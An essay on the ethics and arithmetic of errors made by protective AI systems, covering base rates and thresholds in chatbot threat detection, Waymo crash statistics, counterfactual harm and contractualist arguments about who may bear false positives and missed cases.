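# Who bears the errors of protective AI systems

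## How protective systems fail, and whom each failure hurts

A protective system is an AI system meant to prevent serious harm to people by flagging, scoring, blocking or acting. Companies, hospitals and public agencies use such systems to find threats of violence in private conversations, score reports of child abuse, read cancer scans and drive cars. All of these systems make mistakes, and the mistakes harm people, such as an innocent man the police arrest or a pedestrian a car fails to detect. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists disagree about which ways of distributing these mistakes are acceptable, and much of the disagreement depends on simple arithmetic.

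Some protective systems flag people who never asked for attention. OpenAI runs one on its chatbot, ChatGPT, as described in *Our commitment to community safety* (OpenAI, 2026). Automated tools, including classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), scan what users write. When a tool flags an account, trained staff read the conversation in context and either dismiss the matter, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. If the conversations point to an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police. Anthropic has also reported a user of its chatbot, Claude. The user, a Florida woman, faces a felony charge after telling Claude about violent ideas, according to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026).

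Other protective systems test people who come forward. In breast screening, for example, software reads a woman's scan, and if the software marks a suspicious area, the clinic calls her back. Still others act without a person stepping in, as when a self-driving car detects a pedestrian and brakes.

A protective system flags a person, message, object or scan when it signals that action is needed. A false positive is a flag where there was no danger, and the person concerned is wrongly flagged. A false negative, or missed case, is a real danger that the system did not flag.

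Who suffers from each error depends on the kind of system. In breast screening, the patient bears both errors and also benefits when the software is right. A false positive brings her a needless biopsy and weeks of fear, and a false negative gives her tumour time to grow. When a system flags people, the wrongly flagged user is harmed by a false positive, while the intended victim is harmed by a missed case and benefits from a correct flag. The division is less clear with self-driving cars. A needless emergency stop may injure the passengers or the driver behind, and a pedestrian the car fails to detect may never have chosen to be involved with it.

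### A worked example

If 10 people in a population of 1,000,000 are planning violence, the base rate, or the share of the population in which the danger is present, is 1 in 100,000. Suppose an automated detector catches 9 of the 10 but also wrongly flags 1 in every 1,000 of the other 999,990, or about 1,000 people. The operator then has a list of about 1,009 names, of which 9 are correct. The detector's positive predictive value, the share of its flags that are correct, is just under 0.9%.

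By most standards this is a good detector. It catches 90% of the dangerous people and leaves 99.9% of the harmless ones alone. The trouble comes from the base rate, as the general formula makes plain. Write *b* for the base rate, *s* for the share of real dangers that the detector catches and *f* for the share of harmless people it wrongly flags. Then

positive predictive value = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

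When *b* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless *f* is also tiny. For half of the detector's flags to be right, it could wrongly flag no more than about 1 in 111,000 harmless people.

A test of the same accuracy produces a much smaller share of false flags where the danger is common. Schneier, in *Entries Tagged "base rate"*, considers a test for sociopathy, assuming that 4% of people are sociopaths. If the test is right 99% of the time, for sociopaths and everyone else alike, about 80% of the people it flags are sociopaths. A test of that accuracy, applied to the million people above, produces about 10 correct flags and 10,000 false ones. An accuracy figure without a base rate is therefore almost no help in estimating how many of the flagged people are innocent.

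Human review improves matters a great deal. Suppose that reviewers keep 8 of the 9 right flags and only 1% of the wrong ones. They then report 18 people to the police, 8 rightly and 10 wrongly. Two of the ten planners go unreported, one because the detector never flagged them and one because a reviewer dismissed the flag. The positive predictive value rises from under 1% to 44%, because reviewers are about 89 times as likely to keep a right flag as a wrong one. That gain depends on reviewers checking the flags rather than approving them all, and on their seeing something the detector had not already used, such as the joke three messages earlier.

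The other 990 wrongly flagged people never hear from the police, but a stranger has read their conversations. The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) noted that an earlier generation of tools used data mostly about ordinary, law-abiding people, so false positives could invade their privacy. The intrusion is much milder than an arrest, but it affects 99 times as many innocent people as the wrongful reports do.

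These figures are invented, and real ones are hard to find. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not disclose how many led to arrests or charges, or how many users or conversations they were drawn from. Without outcomes, outsiders cannot estimate the positive predictive value, and a count of referrals does not show how many cases were missed. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but has not listed the measures it will contain.

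One publicly known miss resembles the case of the planner whom a reviewer let go. Before the school massacre at Tumbler Ridge in Canada, OpenAI's system had flagged the attacker's account. About a dozen employees reviewed the conversations, which described scenarios of gun violence, and some recommended calling the Canadian police, according to The Next Web (2026). The company's leadership decided that the case did not meet its standard for a report and banned the account. The attacker opened a second one, which OpenAI did not find until the police released the attacker's name. A better detector would not have prevented the miss, because it happened at the stage meant to correct the detector's errors.

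### Moving the threshold

OpenAI's leadership applied a threshold, the estimated probability of danger above which the system or its operator acts. Lowering the threshold catches more real dangers but also wrongly flags more people.

A surveillance system can flag harmless people by coincidence even when its threshold seems strict. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) models a system that checks 1,000 attributes of each person, such as places visited or payments made, against a list of suspicious ones. A harmless person has a 0.5% chance of matching any given attribute, which makes 5 matches on average, and the system flags anyone with at least 15. The chance that a harmless person is flagged is 0.0226%, or about 226 people in a city of a million harmless people. The chance of matching 15 attributes picked in advance is far smaller, about 3 in 10^35, but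 the system counts matches on any 15 of the 1,000.

Pollanen's model covers only harmless people. To compare both errors, we can add 10 people who are planning violence and assume they match 20 attributes on average, with the same kind of random variation (a Poisson distribution). More matches then mean a higher probability of danger, so each cutoff on the number of matches corresponds to a threshold on that probability.

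| The system flags anyone with at least | Probability of danger for a person exactly at the cutoff | Harmless people flagged | Planners missed, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 matches | about 3 in 1,000,000 | about 31,800 | almost none |
| 15 matches | about 1 in 300 | about 226 | about 1 |
| 20 matches | about 3 in 4 | fewer than 1 | about 5 |

Raising the cutoff from 15 matches to 20 spares more than 200 harmless people but lets three or four more planners through. No cutoff removes both errors, because a few harmless people have many matches by chance and some dangerous people have unremarkable records. Which row an operator should choose depends on how bad each error is. The view favouring the least total harm expresses that comparison as a formula.

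Better information can reduce both errors at once, as the human reviewers did above, but more information alone may not. If the system in Pollanen's model started checking 2,000 attributes and kept its cutoff at 15, a harmless person would average 10 chance matches, and the number of harmless people flagged would rise from 226 to about 83,000. The model treats coincidences as independent. In real life they are not, since someone who visits one street tends to visit the next, so the exact counts matter less than how steeply they rise.

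In practice, thresholds are often written in words, and operators move them by rewording or reinterpreting them. An OpenAI spokesperson described the standard in the Tumbler Ridge case as a "higher threshold", according to The Next Web. By April 2026 the company was describing its criteria for telling the police as flexible, meaning that a user need not have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. In a letter to a Canadian minister, OpenAI promised to keep analysing how it assesses imminent and credible risk. Requiring less explicit evidence lowers the threshold, which should catch more people like the Tumbler Ridge attacker but will also catch more people who were venting or writing fiction. OpenAI has not published figures showing how many people fall into each group.

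### Who can be named, and when

Errors reported as numbers look different once we ask who the people are. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the standard account of this difference in his 1968 essay "The Life You Save May Be Your Own". *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) quotes a passage from it in which a six-year-old girl with brown hair needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will prolong her life until Christmas, and small donations swamp the post office. But hardly anyone donates after a report that, without a sales tax, the hospitals of Massachusetts will deteriorate and preventable deaths will rise slightly.

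The girl is an identified person, meaning a particular person known to face a harm or to have suffered it. The hospital patients are statistical lives, meaning lives saved or lost in a population when nobody can say whose they are. Banzhaf (2014), in *Retrospectives*, recounts that Schelling hoped to get around the moral difficulty of putting a price on a life by thinking about risk instead. An earlier version of that history, Banzhaf's *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)* (2013), illustrates this with a city of one million people where cleaner air cuts each resident's risk of premature death by 1 in 500,000. The policy should save two lives, but nobody can say whose, so economists can ask what the very small reduction in risk is worth to each resident.

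The same history shows that such calculations can leave out the people who bear the losses. In 1950 analysts at RAND, a research group working for the US Air Force, computed which mix of bombers would do the most damage per dollar in a strike on the Soviet Union. They recommended sending large numbers of cheap, vulnerable propeller planes. The analysts had given the crews' lives no weight because they saw no way to quantify them. Air Force commanders, many of them former pilots, were furious.

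A statistical life can become an identified one over time. Jenni and Loewenstein treat the two as ends of a continuum, running from small risks spread over a whole population to certain death for everyone in a known group. If 120 people are likely to die in a plane crash this year, the risk is spread over the millions who fly, but once the plane has gone down, the victims are everyone on board. People usually judge statistical risks ex ante, by each person's prospects before the outcome is known, and the plight of identified victims ex post, after the risk has struck someone.

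Before a system that flags people goes live, everyone it will help or hurt is known only as a statistic. Once it is live, it moves the people it helps and the people it hurts to different points on this continuum.

| Can anyone name them? | Before deployment | At the flag | After the harm, or after the time when it would have happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| The saved | No | Sometimes, if the flagged person has a known target | Seldom with confidence, because the harm did not happen |
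| The wrongly flagged | No | Yes, although nobody yet knows that the flag is wrong | Yes, if the mistake comes to light |
| The victims of missed cases | No | No: there was no flag, or a reviewer dismissed it | Yes |

The people whom protective systems save are the hardest to identify, but some cases point to a particular person. In March 2026, a Florida man repeatedly told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend, and described waiting for her in the car park of a sports facility. OpenAI alerted the FBI, and he later pleaded guilty and was convicted, according to *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026), a report on a Korean news site. OpenAI's alert may have saved her, but nobody can observe what he would have done otherwise, and his lawyer said that he did not own the guns he had claimed to have bought.

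A Brazilian case that Rijo describes is less settled. After a tip from OpenAI reached the authorities through the FBI, police arrested a farmer and accused him of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody and then went home with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from the boy. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that OpenAI gave investigators the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies. Either the son belongs in the top row of the table or the father belongs in the second. Both have been identified, but that doesn't settle whether the system helped the son or harmed the father.

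Cancer screening fits the table less neatly, because the clinic can name every woman whose cancer the software found. But it generally cannot tell which of them would have died had the software missed it, so the lives saved can only be estimated statistically.

The bottom row matters most for the arguments about fairness. Missed cases produce known victims, as false positives do, but later. By September 2026, OpenAI faced 30 new lawsuits over its alleged role in the Tumbler Ridge massacre (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*). A pedestrian whom a self-driving car fails to detect is identified within hours. It would therefore be wrong to treat the wrongly flagged as the only known victims, or the benefits of protection as only a number. Some errors of both kinds stay hidden, though. Most of the 990 people whom the reviewers cleared in the worked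 example will never learn that anyone read their messages, and many victims of missed cases will never find out that a system had a chance to flag the danger.

An operator can therefore expect complaints from identified people it wrongly reported or failed to protect, but very little testimony from the people it saved. Philosophers disagree about whether being identifiable gives anyone a stronger moral claim. On the figures in the worked example, the operator knows before launch that about ten innocent people will face a police report and that the system will miss two real dangers. It can change those numbers but cannot bring both to zero, so it has to decide whom it may make bear the errors, and on what terms.

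## First view: do the least harm in total

The simplest answer is to minimize the total harm from the system's mistakes and from the dangers it fails to stop, regardless of who bears the errors. Consequentialists, who judge acts and policies only by their results, usually start from a principle of equality. John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism*, quoted Jeremy Bentham as saying "everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one". A man wrongly reported to the police counts for one, and so does a woman whose attacker nobody flagged. An operator who spares him a smaller harm by leaving her to suffer a larger one in effect counts him for more.

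Cost-benefit analysts reach a similar view from the practice of government. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in his 2018 book *The Cost-Benefit Revolution* that officials should choose regulations by estimating the good and harm they will do, rather than by intuition or public alarm. The philosopher Alastair Norcross defended a more awkward implication in his 1997 article "Comparing Harms", that enough small harms to many people can outweigh a death. He pointed out that most of us already act on this, since a lower speed limit would save lives and we keep the higher one for convenience.

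The best argument for this view is that any other policy an operator chooses results in more harm than necessary, and somebody has to suffer the extra harm. Often it will be the future victims of missed cases, who cannot object beforehand because nobody knows who they are.

### The threshold rule

Suppose a person has a probability *p* of being dangerous. Let *B* be the harm that a correct flag averts and *C* the harm that a wrong flag does, both in the same unit. By acting, the operator can expect to avert *pB* of harm and to cause (1 − *p*)*C*. It should therefore act when

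*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

The fraction on the right is the threshold. If *B* is 99 times *C*, the threshold is 1%. Of every 100 people exactly at the threshold, one is dangerous, and the harm averted by flagging that person equals the harm done by flagging the other 99. The operator may therefore wrongly flag up to 99 people for each danger it averts.

Doctors have used this formula since 1975, when Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer derived it in the *New England Journal of Medicine* to decide when to treat a patient who may not have the disease. It also fits much stricter standards, such as the one for criminal conviction. The jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold for convicting is a 10/11 probability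 of guilt, or about 91%.

The ratio of 99 to 1 applies only to the least suspicious person the operator flags. Everyone above the threshold is more likely to be dangerous, so the overall ratio is better. The surveillance example, with its million harmless people and 10 planners, shows how much better if we count a missed planner as 99 times as bad as a wrongful flag.

| The system flags anyone with at least | Harmless people flagged | Planners missed | Total harm, in wrongful flags |
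|---|---|---|---|
| 15 matches | 226 | 1.05 | 330 |
| 16 matches | 69 | 1.57 | 224 |
| 17 matches | 20 | 2.21 | 239 |

A cutoff of 16 does the least harm. A person with exactly 16 matches has about a 1.3% chance of being a planner, just over the threshold, while someone with 15 has about a 0.3% chance. At this cutoff the system wrongly flags 69 people and catches between 8 and 9 planners, or about 8 wrongful flags for each correct one.

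The rule also sets a different threshold for each action the operator might take. Reading a conversation does much less harm than sending the police to someone's door, so a reviewer may read one on evidence far too weak to justify a report. This is a reasonable defence of OpenAI's two-stage arrangement.

### Costs outside the formula

*B* is the harm that a flag averts, which can be much smaller than the harm threatened. At Tumbler Ridge the flag was correct, but the ban that followed did not stop the attacker. If only one correct flag in ten leads to effective help, a *B* of 99 times *C* falls to 9.9 times *C*, and the threshold rises from 1% to about 9%. An operator that sets its threshold by the severity of the crime, without checking what the police or social workers do with its reports, will flag far too many people even by its own standard.

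Some harms are also hard to quantify. In the worked example with 10 planners in a million, suppose that having a stranger read your messages is less than 1/99,999 as bad as the harm averted by catching a planner. Under the formula, staff may then read everyone's messages without using a detector. A consequentialist can reply that *C* should include the readers' salaries and the loss to everyone who stops confiding in a chatbot because strangers are reading. I think that reply is right in principle, but nobody has a good estimate of that loss. An analyst who enters zero for it repeats what RAND did with the bomber crews.

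The formula also doesn't account for who bears the harm. In breast screening, *B* and *C* fall on the same patient, but a man wrongly reported for planning a murder is harmed to protect strangers and gets nothing in return. Economists often rely here on a test that Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. A policy passes if the winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers, even if they never do.

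A simple sum also leaves out whether the harm falls on one group. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) imagine two policies that each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. One harms people more or less at random, while the other harms only people from a particular group, such as poor African Americans. The totals are equal, but most people would feel quite differently about the two policies. Consequentialists can give extra weight to harms that fall on the badly off, or count the distrust that follows when one neighbourhood bears all the errors. Either change makes the view more plausible, but an operator can then no longer apply it by counting errors.

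### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the best real test of this view, because their errors and the human errors they replace cause the same kinds of injury. This makes the total harm easy to compare, whereas in policing someone would first have to decide how many wrongful arrests are as bad as a murder.

The largest set of figures comes from the Safety Impact page of Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo takes its crash data from the reports it must file with NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, and counts crashes regardless of fault. It compares them with police-reported crashes involving human drivers in the same areas, leaves out freeways, and adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

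| Type of crash | Fewer than human drivers over the same distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 55 | 95% |
| Any injury | 841 | 82% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 87 | 93% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 56 | 86% |

People fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the injury crash rate it uses for human drivers to compensate. This adjustment favours the company. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes shrinks from 82% to about 74%. The figure for serious injuries does not include this adjustment.

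Waymo says it has not driven enough to draw conclusions about deaths. At the human rate in the areas the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) studied, we would expect only about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped beforehand. We therefore can't learn much from the figures about how safe the cars would be on a snowy rural highway.

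The IIHS, an insurer-funded research body, checked the claim by another method. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read descriptions of driverless-car crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Their rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower. The estimated rate of crashes involving cyclists was 19% higher than for human drivers, but this estimate is based on only three crashes and is compatible with anything from a large reduction to a large increase.

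The results also vary by city. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, only 35% lower in San Francisco and, on a small sample, 4% higher in Austin, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. Streetsblog USA (2026) noted that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistent police reporting. The comparison there also included Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo stayed roughly within the city.

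Teoh and colleagues warn against reading too much into their result, because a crash rate below the human average does not make a car "safe" when that average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Streetsblog USA made the same complaint in its headline, calling the human bar far too low. For someone who wants the least total harm, though, the right comparison is with whoever would otherwise have driven, drunk drivers included. A robotaxi often replaces a taxi or ride-hailing driver, who may be better or worse than average, and Waymo says no public data allow that comparison.

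Their other criticism is that empty cars add traffic, which could add to the total harm. About half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, though that also lowers the number of people at risk. By Waymo's figures, each of its miles carries about 18% of the injury-crash risk of a human-driven mile. If fewer than 18% of its miles replaced human driving and the rest were new traffic, injuries would go up. That seems unlikely for a taxi service, but the crash rates alone cannot rule it out.

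Crash totals also leave out dangers that have not yet hurt anyone. In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether Waymo had fixed a fault that made its cars drive past stopped school buses, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Most of the reported incidents happened after the date Waymo gave for having the corrected software fully in place. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, but a proper estimate of total harm would include the risk to the children getting off those buses.

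Some people have already been harmed. Teoh and colleagues note that the National Transportation Safety Board is investigating a crash in which a driverless Waymo struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. Barmann (2026) writes in *Elderly Man Killed By Tesla In Self-Driving Mode on I-80 In Vallejo* that in October 2026 a Tesla, reportedly in "Full Self-Driving" mode, killed a 71-year-old pedestrian in Vallejo, California. That system assists a human driver who must stay alert, so the Waymo figures don't apply to it.

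Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), drew a consequentialist conclusion from the IIHS study. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, he complained that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND made a bolder version of the argument in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). In most of the futures they modelled, releasing cars only 10% safer than the average human driver saved more lives than waiting years for nearly perfect ones.

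The record since then supports Adkins better than it supports RAND. Waymo expanded with cars that crashed far less often than people do, so its success does not show whether society should accept a car that is only slightly safer. A test vehicle from Uber killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a car from Cruise later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. According to Teoh and colleagues, those two crashes were enough to damage public confidence and shut down both companies' programmes. Early errors can therefore delay the technology that early release is meant to speed up, and a calculation of total harm has to include that delay.

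### When the victims change

Suppose human drivers injure 100 pedestrians a year in a city, and a driverless fleet would injure 90. If those 90 are all among the original 100, the fleet spares ten people and makes nobody worse off. If they are 90 different people, the fleet spares all 100 but injures 90 who would otherwise have been unharmed. The total is the same in both cases, but many people find the second fleet much harder to defend.

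In *Counterfactual harm* (2022), Richens, Beard and Thompson turned this difference into a measure. Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments have an 80% recovery rate, but according to the paper, doctors systematically prefer Treatment 1.

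To explain the preference, they compare each patient's outcome with what would have happened under a default action, here no treatment. Harm is how much worse off the patient ends up than under the default, or zero if the patient is no worse off. Benefit is measured the same way for patients who end up better off. Treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0 because nobody who dies after it would have lived without it. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, half of whom would have recovered untreated, so its expected harm is 0.1.

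| | Recovery rate | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Net gain over no treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Richens and colleagues prove that benefit minus harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the default. Someone who looks only at the net gain will therefore accept any amount of extra harm for an equal amount of extra benefit. Richens and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty, λ times the expected harm, from the expected utility. When λ is zero, this is the plain consequentialist's rule. When λ is 1, it takes two units of benefit to justify one unit of harm, and Treatment 1 wins by 0.8 to 0.7.

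The same penalty raises the threshold for acting. If the default is to have no system, the system harms a person it wrongly flags, because the police would otherwise have left him alone, but it doesn't harm the victim of an attack it misses, because the attack would have happened anyway. (Whether failing to protect someone is less bad than harming them is a separate dispute.) The penalty therefore applies only to wrongful flags, and the threshold becomes (1 + λ)*C* / (*B* + (1 + λ)*C*). If *B* is 99 times *C*, an operator who counts harm ten times as heavily as benefit should act at about 9% instead of 1%.

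This objection is weak against Waymo's record but strong against the early release that RAND recommended. As Richens and colleagues stress, outcome statistics don't show which victims are new, but they do limit how many there can be. Waymo's cars had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, where human drivers would have had about 93. At worst, all 7 were new and the cars prevented all 93 of the others. Even then, the cars did less harm than human drivers would have, unless a new injury counts more than 13 times as heavily as a prevented one. A fleet that is only 10% safer, like the one with 90 victims, could do more harm than human drivers as soon as a new injury counts 1.12 times as much.

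A death in Dallas shows how hard it is to tell which individual victims an AI system harmed. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that, according to police, a car hit a man in August 2026 and sent him into a driverless Waymo in the opposite lane. To judge whether the Waymo harmed him, we would need to know whether he would have survived if a person had been driving it, or if the lane had been empty.

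Those two comparisons could give different answers, and Beckers and colleagues think the choice of default is the measure's weak point. If the default is no treatment, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody. Someone who wanted only to minimise harm would then prefer no treatment to Treatment 2, although 30 more patients in every 100 would die without it. The criticism is less damaging to the penalty that Richens and colleagues propose, because their calculation still includes benefits. Under that penalty, no treatment scores better than Treatment 2 only if λ is above 3. Richens and colleagues also allow other defaults, such as standard medical practice.

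Beckers and colleagues prefer to take a cure as the default, since good treatments exist, and to compare each treatment with all the alternatives. Treatment 2 then harms the 20% of patients it kills. Treatment 1 harms 16%, because 20% of patients die after receiving it and four-fifths of those would have survived with Treatment 2. The gap shrinks from ten percentage points to four, so much of the moral difference between the treatments depends on what we think the patient was entitled to expect.

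Some statisticians would drop the distinction. According to Beckers and colleagues, Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn defend the usual rule of treating a patient if treatment improves the average chance of recovery, and Aaron Sarvet and Mats Stensrud extend it to choosing the option with the highest expected utility. Both rules are equivalent to setting λ at zero.

To see the appeal of this view, suppose a third treatment cures 85% of patients and kills 15%. Its expected harm is 0.075, so with λ at 1 it scores 0.775, and a harm-averse doctor chooses Treatment 1, which scores 0.8. Five more patients in every 100 die as a result. Their families could fairly ask why those deaths counted for less because the disease caused them. Where the totals are equal, however, a consequentialist loses nothing by choosing the policy that harms fewer people who would otherwise have been safe. Such cases may be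 fairly common. When Richens and colleagues applied their measure to a model of drug doses fitted to trial data, they found doses that were just as effective as those chosen by the standard method and much less harmful.

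## Second view: justify the system by each person's prospects

Contractualists think a policy is right only if the operator can justify it to each person it affects. They hold that smaller gains to other people, however many, cannot outweigh one person's serious objection. An operator who minimises total harm can tell a wrongly reported man only that strangers gained more than he lost, and they think he deserves a better answer.

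Most of this debate starts from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*. Scanlon argues that an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen 2019) sets out two rules for when rejecting a principle is reasonable. First, people may object only to what a principle does to them personally, not to its effect on a group or on overall welfare. Second, a burden on one person is no reason to reject a principle if every alternative would burden someone else much more. The objection a person has under these rules is called that person's complaint.

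*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) describes a choice between saving Ann from a terminal illness and sparing any number of other people a mild headache. No one with a headache has a complaint nearly as strong as Ann's, so a contractualist saves Ann even if billions of people get headaches. Norcross, who thinks enough small harms can outweigh a death, would let Ann die if the number of headaches were large enough.

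Ann's case involves no uncertainty, but protective systems, like most human activity, deal almost entirely with risks. Fried (2012) pointed out in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that even a gun aimed at someone's head may misfire. Contractualists therefore have to decide how strong a complaint against a risk is. Ex ante contractualists discount the harm by the person's own chance of suffering it, so a 1-in-1,000 risk of death gives someone a complaint a thousandth as strong as certain death would. Ex post contractualists count the harm in full once we can foresee that somebody will suffer it.

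James (2012) defended the ex ante version in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, because most public policy would be hard to justify if objections to actual outcomes counted at full strength. James also allowed that the relevant risk depends on who is deciding. One driver going to the shop can ignore the tiny chance of killing someone, but a regulator who oversees thousands of such trips may have to take it into account. A company that scans people's conversations for years is in the regulator's position and should consider each user's risk over the whole period.

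Frick's *Contractualism and social risk* (2015) developed the version that most critics now discuss. Scanlon had defended the ex post view in his book, but he later changed his position and credited an earlier draft of Frick's article.

### Frick's vaccines

A virus will kill one million children unless we produce a vaccine, and we can produce only one kind. A partial vaccine would save every child, but the virus would permanently paralyse one of each child's legs. A risky vaccine would independently give each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of getting no protection and dying. A selective vaccine would fully protect 999,000 children but do nothing for the other 1,000 because of their genes, and we know those children's names.

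Rüger scores a life in full health at 10, a life with a paralysed leg at 8 and death at 0.

| Vaccine | Expected score for each child | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| Partial | 8 | 8,000,000 |
| Risky | 9.99 | 9,990,000 |
| Selective | 10 for most children, 0 for the 1,000 named children | 9,990,000 |

Someone who cares only about the total will be indifferent between the risky and selective vaccines and prefer either to the partial one. Frick ranks the risky vaccine first, the partial vaccine second and the selective vaccine last. A named child would lose 8 points if we chose the selective vaccine over the partial one, while each of the other children would lose only 2 if we chose the partial vaccine over the selective one. The named children have the stronger complaint, even though the others outnumber them 999 to 1.

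The risky vaccine will also leave about 1,000 children to die. The chance that every child survives it is less than 1 in 10^434. Frick thinks we can still justify it to all of them. If we were choosing for Ann alone and cared only about her, we would pick the risky vaccine, because it gives her 9.99 rather than 8. It would still be the better choice if a paralysed leg reduced the value of her life by only slightly more than a thousandth. The same reasoning holds for every other child. We can therefore tell the parents of a child who died that we chose what was best for that child given everything we knew. We could never say this to the parents of a child whose name was on the list, because we would have known that this particular child would die, rather than only that some child would.

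A critic might answer that some deaths were certain, so we should not discount the complaints of the children who die. Frick replies with the case of Clara, who faces the same choice on her own. If Clara takes the risky vaccine and dies, she has no complaint against the decision. As Suikkanen explains the reply, a child who dies among the million differs from Clara only in that, if this child had survived, some other child would have died. Contractualists accept only personal complaints, and the other child's hypothetical death is no burden on this child, so it cannot give this child a complaint that Clara lacks.

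### Prospects under a protective system

In *Algorithmic Decision Making and Morally Permissible Risk Imposition*, Holm and Loi apply this kind of reasoning to software that scores loan applicants or criminal defendants. Everyone the software classifies faces some chance of a mistake. Developers can estimate that chance from past data and multiply it by the harm the mistake would do. Holm and Loi argue that an algorithm treats someone wrongly exactly when it imposes a risk of misclassification that the person could reasonably reject.

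What a person could reasonably reject depends on the benefits too. Let *q* be the chance that a protective system saves a given person and *B* the value of being saved. Let *r* be the chance that it wrongly flags the same person and *C* the cost of that. The person's prospect, compared with having no system, is

*qB* − *rC*.

In the earlier example of a million people, reviewers report 8 planners and 10 innocent people, and clear another 990 after reading their conversations. Suppose that each planner threatens one person, that half of the correct reports lead to effective help, and that everyone is equally likely to be threatened or wrongly flagged. Suppose also that a person gains an arbitrary 1,000,000 points if saved, loses 50,000 if wrongly reported, and loses 1,000 if a stranger reads their conversation.

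Each person then has a 4-in-a-million chance of being saved, which is worth 4 points. Against this stand 0.5 points for the risk of a wrongful report and 0.99 for the risk that a reviewer reads an innocent conversation. The net prospect is a gain of 2.51 points. Everyone gains beforehand, as with the risky vaccine, so the operator can justify the system even to the ten people it will wrongly report. (The planners lose, but wanting to attack someone undisturbed is no ground for a reasonable complaint.)

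An operator minimising total harm would also approve this system. When everyone has the same chances, each person's prospect is the total gain divided by the number of people, so both methods give the same answer. Fried concluded that many contractualist principles seem to be aggregation under another name, and that the rest would forbid almost all ordinary activity if we applied them outside a few odd cases. James accepts part of this. He thinks some aggregation is unavoidable and proper in public life, and that contractualists should separate it from the kind that sacrifices individuals.

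The two methods give different results when people's chances are unequal. Suppose the detector wrongly flags only people in one part of the population, perhaps because it misreads their slang, while everyone still has the same chance of being saved.

| People who share all the wrong flags | Expected cost to each | Expected benefit to each | Net prospect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1.49 | 4 | +2.51 |
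| 250,000 | 5.96 | 4 | −1.96 |
| 100,000 | 14.9 | 4 | −10.9 |

The total gain is 2.51 million points in every row, but the size of the complaints varies. When 250,000 people share the errors, each of them loses 1.96 points if the system runs, and everyone else loses 4 if it does not, so the system is permissible even though it leaves a quarter of the population worse off. When 100,000 people share the errors, each has a complaint of 10.9 points against other people's 4, so the operator must repair the system or switch it off. The verdict changes at about 186,000 people. The calculation does not require groups to face equal risks. A group could receive several times its share of the wrong flags and still have no complaint if the protection was worth more to its members than the harm from those flags.

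Frick calls a case "competitive" ex ante if improving some people's prospects always worsens other people's. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer 2025) discusses an extreme example in which one group gets all the benefits and another bears all the risk. Ten million people live under flight paths and never fly. Each has a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of severe injury from falling aircraft parts, so about ten of them will be hurt, including an Amish farmer who loses an arm. An ex ante contractualist permits air travel, whatever compensation the farmer may deserve, because a would-be passenger has a stronger complaint about never being able to fly than someone on the ground has about a one-in-a-million risk.

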